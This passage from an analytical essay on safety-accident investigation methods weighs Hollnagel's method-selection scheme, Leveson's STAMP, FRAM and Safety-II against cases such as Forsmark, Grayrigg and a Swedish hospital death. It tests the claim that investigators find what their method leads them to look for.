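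| 5. Were the consequences familiar? | Yes | No, one fault disabled two systems meant to be independent |
| 6. Were they in proportion to the initial event? | Roughly | No, a fault outside the plant disabled half its emergency power |

Questions 1 to 3 concern tractability, and questions 4 to 6 concern coupling. A "yes" answer suggests a tractable or loosely coupled system. The sensor fault therefore belongs with RCA and the other simple methods, which is how the plant treated it.

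Forsmark is clearly a case of tight coupling, but the answers on tractability are mixed. KSU says the crew kept control of the situation throughout. The German environment agency, UBA, says in its chronicle of events that they lacked full control of the reactor for more than 20 minutes. Even the answer to question 1 is debatable, because the operators recognised the situation from simulator training although the safety analysis had not covered its cause. Hollnagel and Speziali give no rule for combining mixed answers, so an investigator could defend either MTO or FRAM.

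Judging by Forsmark, the first three questions also seem to be a poor test of tractability. They are mostly about whether people had met such an event before and could cope with it, while the definition is about whether anyone can describe how the system works. The crew at Forsmark coped well with a failure that experts could not fully explain. Three weeks later, KTH's *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006) concluded that the supplier had not fully explained why two of the four battery-backed supplies failed. Six months after that, KSU could say only that small differences between the circuits were probably responsible.

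### Can the scheme pick the right method?

The scheme is circular because investigators must answer the six questions before they investigate. Hollnagel and Speziali admit that the answers therefore depend on an informal first impression of what happened.

In the scalding example, all six answers point to RCA. Scalds are familiar, the plant has procedures for them, and someone shuts off the steam quickly. The accident involves one worker at one valve, and a burn is an expected result of escaping steam. But the version in which nothing failed calls for FRAM. The questions deal mostly with how an accident looks and how far it spread, and an accident that looks ordinary can have an unusual explanation.

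Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Accident Analysis Models and Methods*, turn the six questions into a checklist for safety professionals. As a partial remedy, they suggest that investigators consider a more powerful method if theirs leaves gaps in their understanding. This is sensible, but it works only if investigators notice the gaps, and they might not notice any in the scald case because a misread label would seem to explain it completely.

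The placement of the methods is also open to question. Hollnagel and Speziali based it on each method's assumptions and do not report trials of the nine methods on different kinds of accident. Underwood and Waterson, who grouped methods on the same diagram, call the boundaries between their own groups notional. Hollnagel devised two of the nine methods, CREAM and FRAM, and the survey puts FRAM in the most demanding group. There is no sign that he rigged the result, since Leveson's STAMP is in the same group. But the survey describes FRAM as extensively used in several fields and STAMP as not widely used, although its main source for each dates from 2004. An independent comparison would have been more convincing.

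Perrow's dimensions have critics too. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, a 2025 article, there are several types of both complexity and coupling, and some systems that rank high on both, such as nuclear weapons systems, have very few accidents. The low number of accidents counts more against Perrow's claim that accidents in such systems are inevitable than against the survey, which uses the diagram to determine what kind of explanation an accident needs, because accidents can be rare and still hard to explain. But if there are several types of coupling, a single scale from loose to tight may group different kinds of accidents together.

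In its foreword, SKI recommends choosing an appropriate method "so that the root causes can be identified", and names FRAM and STAMP as suitable for the most demanding accidents. But Hollnagel and Speziali say that the systemic approach avoids the need to look for a root cause. An investigator who followed the foreword literally would sometimes choose FRAM to look for root causes, which is not what the method is meant for.

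### Leveson's objection to "intractable"

Leveson disputes the notion of intractability, although the survey lists her method among those for intractable systems. She is responding to Hollnagel's 2014 book, which defines the term almost as he did in 2008. She addresses the three parts of the definition in turn.

Hollnagel says that people only partly know how an intractable system works. Leveson replies that engineers know the principles behind safety-critical systems because they design them, and that if they didn't, they should not ask anyone to operate those systems. Hollnagel also says that an intractable system needs an elaborate description. Leveson answers that the amount of detail belongs to the description, not the system, and that even a suburban railway, one of his examples of a tractable system, needs plenty. Finally, Hollnagel says that an intractable system changes before anyone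 can finish describing it. Leveson thinks this applies only to natural or other non-engineered systems, since cars and aeroplanes do not change that fast and even emergency services mostly work to plans made in advance.

Her point about detail is right, but it does little to weaken the case for using tractability. Hollnagel and Speziali chose tractability because they thought complexity depended on how a system is described. Her point about design is stronger, because it is easy to call a system intractable when nobody has tried hard enough to understand it.

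Forsmark shows the limits of her argument, however. Engineers had designed every part of the emergency power supply, and people knew the principles of each part but not how the whole would behave. In 2005 the plant replaced the devices meant to disconnect the generators if their frequency fell too low. Unlike the old ones, the new devices worked only if the three phases of the current were connected in the right order. Nobody realised this, and the tests did not reveal that the order was wrong. If the new devices had worked, the two dead emergency systems would have received power automatically.

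Leveson would hardly be surprised, since STAMP exists to analyse interactions of this kind. But STAMP requires the analyst to set out who controls what, which assumes that someone can describe the system well enough to do so. She and Hollnagel therefore disagree on substance as well as terminology. She would respond to Forsmark by improving the description and the design, while he doubts that any description of such a system will ever be complete. When choosing a method, it is safer to treat tractability as a matter of degree and to assess it for the work under way at the time, not for the whole plant.

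### Did the newest methods fall behind?

Hollnagel and Speziali expected their scheme to become outdated. They wrote that within five to ten years, the methods in the most demanding group would start to move towards the least demanding one, because systems would change while the methods stayed the same. They hoped more powerful methods would exist by then.

In *Systemic accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2013) interviewed 42 safety experts in ten countries, including nine full-time accident investigators. Most of the practitioners did not know of STAMP, FRAM or Accimap. The sample was not representative, but the finding hardly suggests that people had outgrown these methods, which were supposed to be falling behind after five years.

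Both methods were still spreading in 2025 and 2026. STAMP now has two main offshoots: STPA, for finding hazards in advance, and CAST, for investigating accidents afterwards. In March 2025 SAE International, an engineering standards body, published *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries*. A year later, Poole (2026), in *STPA Adoption in a Large Defence Organisation*, described 18 months of adopting STPA at the British submarine builder BAE Systems Submarines. The work had no formal results yet, but he called it "one of the most valuable things we've done". *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists earlier uses of CAST on the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis.

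FRAM has become especially popular in health care, where researchers mostly use it to study everyday work. *Beyond Resource Expansion*, an October 2026 article, uses it to model how hospitals cope with a surge of patients. Other researchers still apply it to accidents. França, Neves and colleagues reanalyse a ship's grounding at night in *FRAM Analysis of a Berthing Accident in a High-Throughput Brazilian Port*. A lack of time and training limits FRAM's use more than competition from newer methods does. *A new approach to identifying safety measures across transfers of care* reports that England has few if any courses in building a FRAM model, and that each stage takes a lot of staff time.

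Wide use does not prove that a method is still adequate, and Hollnagel would say the same about RCA. A proper test of the forecast would need recent accidents that competent users of FRAM or STAMP had tried and failed to explain. There are only hints that these methods may be falling short. Moreira and Lahoz (2025), in *Key Insights and Findings from the STAMP Workshops at MIT*, reviewed workshops held between 2012 and 2024 and found that participants struggled to apply STPA to very large systems. They also saw a need for versions adapted to AI systems whose decisions are hard to inspect.

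The forecast wrongly assumed that the methods would not change. Moreira and Lahoz describe how basic tutorials gave way to more sophisticated versions of STPA, with new software and new ways of generating accident scenarios. They also report that some industries with long-standing safety cultures resisted the new methods, including nuclear power, the industry for which Hollnagel and Speziali had written their survey.

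## How well the evidence supports the principle

Choosing an investigation method carefully is worthwhile only if different methods lead investigators to different findings. Much of the research on this comes from a Swedish project that Hollnagel took part in, so the team was hardly neutral about his principle.

### Eight manuals, one kind of model

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight accident investigation manuals and compared three aspects of them:

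- the accident model, or how the manual assumes that factors interact to cause or prevent accidents;
- the scope, or which kinds of factor the manual covers;
- the system of investigation, or the activities that make up an investigation.

All eight manuals used complex linear models, the family that includes the Swiss cheese model, and generally covered people, technology, organisation and information. The project's final report, *Olycksutredning och sedan?* ("Accident investigation, and then?"; Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues, 2012), adds that the manuals gave strong support for analysing accidents and writing reports, but weaker and more uneven support for designing, introducing and following up remedies.

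The 2009 article also named a companion principle, What-You-Find-Is-What-You-Fix (WYFIWYF), the idea that organisations fix the causes that investigators find. If investigators decide that a worker was scalded because he misread a label, the plant replaces the label.

The team concluded that the causes found in an investigation reflect the assumptions of its accident model. But a manual shows what investigators are supposed to look for, not what they find or would have found with a different manual. The team also could not compare different families of model, because all eight manuals used the same one. The study does establish that manuals contain accident models, which must be true for the principle to hold. If the principle is right, the similarity between the manuals is worrying, because an accident that did not fit this kind of model would be hard to explain with any of the eight.

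### Investigators do not fix everything they find

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 Swedish investigators for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010) to learn what happens in practice. Six worked in health care, four on roads, three each in rail, shipping and nuclear power, and three at the work environment authority.

The team now treated WYFIWYF as an ideal, in which investigators identify the causes and then propose remedies for them. Many things led investigators away from it, and most resembled the organisational problems that contribute to accidents rather than errors of reasoning. According to the 2012 report, investigators chose remedies partly by which causes were most important and partly by how easy it was to think of a concrete proposal. They also met resistance from the organisations that had to act. Some objected to the cost, some did not want to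 follow the rules, some demanded a stronger justification, and some did not consider safety very important.

Many investigations also stopped once they reached "preventable causes", meaning causes that had a practical remedy. In these cases the available remedies influenced which causes the investigators found, the reverse of "What-You-Find-Is-What-You-Fix" (WYFIWYF).

These are different problems. Suppose an investigator learns that the scalded worker's shift was short-staffed, but recommends only a new label because the plant will not pay for more people. Readers of the report can still see that staffing was a problem. If the investigator never asks about staffing because nothing can be done about it, the report will not mention the shortage. This is worse, because managers who later look for patterns across many reports will miss it.

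The same project surveyed 108 investigators in health care, transport, nuclear power and the rescue services. In *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, Rollenhagen, Westerlund and colleagues (2010) report that the investigators spent comparatively little time on recommendations and had little support for them. The investigators also made little use of risk analyses and audits, which might have revealed problems that the accident itself did not.

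Investigators disagreed about whether the "human factor" was the dominant cause of accidents. WYLFIWYF concerns prior beliefs like this one, but a questionnaire about beliefs cannot show whether investigators who held it found more human error. Most respondents also thought their investigations were free from pressure to reach a particular conclusion. This is weak evidence against the wider 2019 version of the principle, which includes pressure to find a culprit, and hardly any evidence against the original version, because an investigator can follow a manual's assumptions without feeling any pressure.

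### Three models of one derailment

A more direct test is to apply several models to the same accident. On 23 February 2007, an express train derailed near Grayrigg in the north of England, killing one passenger and seriously injuring 30 other people. It had run over a faulty set of points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks. The bars holding these rails in position had failed one after another. Five days earlier, a manager who had volunteered to inspect the track had forgotten to check the points, and the maintenance records wrongly showed that he had.

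Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, analysed the derailment with three models. One was the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) model, which is based on the Swiss cheese model. The other two, STAMP and AcciMap, were systemic. AcciMap charts decisions and events at every level from government down to equipment. Underwood applied the ATSB model and STAMP, and Waterson applied AcciMap. Both took their facts from the official report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), and they resolved any disagreements by discussion until they reached a consensus.

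All three analyses included the deteriorating points, the missed inspection and the way Network Rail, which runs the track, managed maintenance. They differed in other respects:

| | ATSB model | AcciMap | STAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the system responsible for safety | Little shown | Little shown | Shown explicitly |
| Missing feedback to management | Not on the chart | Not on the chart | Included |
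| Information missing from the official report | Relatively little | The role of national government | Whether the system had become riskier over time |
| Time needed | About half as long as STAMP | About half as long as STAMP | Longest |

The accounts overlap but differ in emphasis, as the weak reading of WYLFIWYF predicts. The strong reading, on which the method determines the findings, fits less well, because the evidence led Underwood to change the model. The ATSB model officially has five levels, but Underwood added a sixth for the regulator because RAIB had investigated it, as the ATSB itself had sometimes done.

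However, agreement was likely because the same two people worked from the same report and settled their differences by discussion. They could not test whether a model influences what evidence investigators collect, because RAIB had already collected it. The gaps in the official report suggest that a model might have this influence. An investigator using AcciMap from the start would have had a reason to ask about the government, and one using STAMP would have had a reason to ask how the railway had changed. Underwood and Waterson caution that RAIB might have lacked the time or evidence to answer these questions anyway.

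### Three investigations of one death

In *One event, three investigations* (2017), Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson studied an event that separate organisations had investigated. In October 2010, a patient was recovering from heart valve surgery at a Swedish university hospital. Her intensive care unit was running out of beds, so doctors moved her to the cardiology unit, where a nurse found her lifeless that night.

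The hospital investigated for four months and wrote 14 pages. The national health regulator took 24 months and wrote 18. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, which mostly deals with accidents in areas such as transport, took 33 months and wrote 81.

Wrigstad and colleagues cited WYLFIWYF as a reason why organisations with different roles might explain the death differently, but the explanations were very similar. The hospital and the accident authority each identified four causes, and both lists included a poor handover between staff and the lack of a clear routine for patients placed in another unit. Every cause on both lists lay within the hospital and dated from the last six hours of the patient's life. The regulator mainly reviewed the hospital's work and added no causes.

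Wrigstad and colleagues think the three organisations all assumed that accidents are departures from a safe norm. If so, the case is consistent with WYLFIWYF, because similar assumptions led to similar findings. But the similarity has simpler explanations. The handover may really have been poor, and the later investigators probably used the hospital's report as a main source.

The case also shows why the principle is hard to test. Whether reports agree or differ, its supporters can say that the investigators' assumptions did too. To avoid this, researchers need to establish what investigators assume before looking at what they find. Wrigstad and colleagues instead inferred the assumptions from the reports. Reiman and Rollenhagen see a similar problem with theories of safety, which can survive even a major accident because people explain it afterwards in a way that fits the theory.

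One detail counts against the strong reading. Staff told the accident authority that they had noticed no alarms from the patient's heart monitor, but the manufacturer's files showed that someone had silenced four "red alarms" at the control centre. The investigators' assumptions might explain why they checked the files, but the files would have contained the same record whatever the investigators assumed.

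### Experiments on investigators' judgement

Experimenters can control what investigators know, but this usually makes the study less realistic. In *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies*, Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005) point out that earlier studies had people judge causes from information they were given, whereas real investigators must also decide what to find out. Woodcock and colleagues developed simulated investigations to include this step.

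Woodcock and Tsao (2005), in *Comparison of simulated accident investigations performed by groups comprised of homogenous "type"*, gave 300 safety representatives a hypothetical accident to investigate. Most groups uncovered about half of the facts, whether or not they related to the cause. The groups used few of these facts in their conclusions, which were mostly inferences about "root causes". This suggests that assumptions can matter even after investigators have collected good evidence, because they may not use it.

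The representatives had just attended a seminar on human error, so the strong reading predicts that they would find plenty of it. Yet all the groups tended not to attribute errors to the injured person, even though the story included some. Perhaps they were reluctant to blame a victim, in which case a social norm outweighed what the seminar had taught them to look for.

Another experiment used a fixed account of a workplace accident, written to implicate a worker and a tyre equally. Professional investigators tended to blame the worker, but still believed they were being objective. Because the account was balanced, the imbalance must have come from them. This supports the weak reading, although the assumptions came from the investigators themselves rather than from a method.

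Occupational Health & Safety's *Cognitive Bias in OHS Investigation* (2024) describes an experiment on the influence of other people's opinions. Participants read two opinions about an event, one from an investigator with a public safety background and one from an investigator with an industry background. The researchers varied which investigator gave which opinion, and expected participants to side with the investigator who shared their background. The investigator's identity did influence participants, but not as the researchers had predicted, and too few people from industry took part to allow a comparison. Prior affiliations may therefore matter without reliably predicting what someone will conclude.

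These experiments mostly compare people or sources of information. A better test of Hollnagel's claim about methods would randomly assign investigators to different methods and let them collect their own evidence about the same accident.

### Is the problem the method or the analyst?

If methods determined findings, two people using the same method should reach the same result. Underwood and Waterson doubted that they always would. Without testing reliability, they judged it to be moderate for the ATSB model and STAMP, and low for AcciMap because it came with less guidance. In *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)*, Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson (2022) define blind spots as issues that investigations systematically fail to address, and trace them either to gaps in the methods or to the pressures of work on the people using them.

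Dien, Dechy and Guillaume (2012), in *Accident investigation*, argue that the analyst matters as much as the method. They cite a 2001 survey of 49 European organisations, only 20% of which recommended a specific investigation method. Where there is no specific method, investigators must get their assumptions from somewhere else, such as their training or employer.

Dien and colleagues also describe the explosion at a gas plant in Longford, Australia. According to a book by Andrew Hopkins, the plant's owner and the courts reached different conclusions about the causes, and Hopkins reached a third set in his own analysis. Unlike the investigations of the hospital death, these analyses diverged as WYLFIWYF would predict. But the owner and the courts also had different interests and purposes, so the case supports the wider version of the principle more than the claim about accident models.

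An analyst's position can limit an investigation too. Dien and colleagues say that analysts in local management may ignore causes that only head office could correct. Outsiders find it easier to ask awkward questions, but may not understand the organisation's history or who holds power in it.

They propose investigating accidents more deeply, and they think that methods, analysts and access to information all need to improve. They admire the investigation of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, which went back about 22 years to the first shuttle launch and examined the effects of political decisions about NASA's budget. They have their own version of Hollnagel's principle, "We only find what we are looking for", and they see it as a reason to teach analysts more about how organisations fail, so that they know what to look for.

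That is a good answer to the weak reading, because if assumptions only make some findings more likely, analysts can improve their findings by learning about more kinds of cause. For major accidents, Dien and colleagues also suggest running several analyses in parallel and comparing the results, which they admit would take a lot of time and money. The Swedish hospital case suggests that this time and money would be wasted unless the teams collected their own evidence and started from different assumptions.

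### Does FRAM find variability because it looks for it?

Hollnagel's principle should apply to his own method. FRAM requires the analyst to describe how each function in a system varies, so the analyst will find variability. In one respect FRAM is more vulnerable to this problem than root cause analysis, because someone who looks for a broken part may discover that nothing broke, but work always varies. If a defective seal had caused the scald, a FRAM analyst could still have found that crews sometimes switched the pipes over early.

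Hollnagel also makes assumptions about accidents in general. In their article for IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, he and Macleod give examples of pre-defined models, from the domino model to STAMP, but don't include FRAM, Hollnagel's own method. They also say that linear models are no longer adequate for modern process plants. They may be right, but an investigator who accepts this has ruled out linear explanations before visiting the plant.

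The same problem affects the "new view" of safety, a loose group of approaches that includes resilience engineering and Hollnagel's Safety-II, which studies how work succeeds. In a paper from the June conference at Lund, collected in *20-Year Jubilee of the MSc Programme in Human Factors and System Safety* (Woltjer and Bergström, 2026), Carsten Busch writes that the new view does not accept human error as a valid type of cause, but regards it as a judgement made in hindsight. Investigators who agree will not report human error as a cause, whatever the evidence.

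Hollnagel never claimed to be exempt from the principle, since he applied it to most human endeavours. He could also reasonably reply that FRAM's assumptions exclude less than those of some other methods. A FRAM analyst can describe a misread label as an unusually large variation, whereas the chart used in AEB has no place for normal work. A FRAM analysis also concludes that particular variations combined to cause the accident, not just that work varies, and this conclusion can be wrong. If the other crew had not switched the pipes over early, the explanation of the scald would fail.

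Hollnagel could also cite the seven papers that Bram Couteaux and Anthony Smoker reviewed at the Lund conference, all of which had used Safety-II and reported empirical findings. In the most impressive paper, Couteaux studied 5,000 flights to learn how pilots achieve a stable approach to landing, rather than focusing on the minority of approaches that were unstable. This led to changes in procedures and training, and unstable approaches reportedly fell by 37% after one year. The result suggests that looking for success can reveal something useful, but it is not conclusive, because other changes might have contributed and Couteaux was reviewing his own work. Five of the seven papers were conference papers, mostly abstracts.

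Two of the other papers, on Beijing taxis and merchant shipping, compared Safety-II with the conventional approach. Individual factors stood out when the researchers thought in terms of risk and accidents, and organisational factors became more prominent when they asked how resilience comes about. Couteaux and Smoker take this as a sign of what Safety-II can add. WYLFIWYF would also predict this result, since the principle applies to Safety-II as much as to the conventional approach.

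FRAM therefore needs the same test as other methods. Before starting an investigation, its users should say what evidence would persuade them that the accident happened mainly because a part broke, and that any normal variations they find made no difference.
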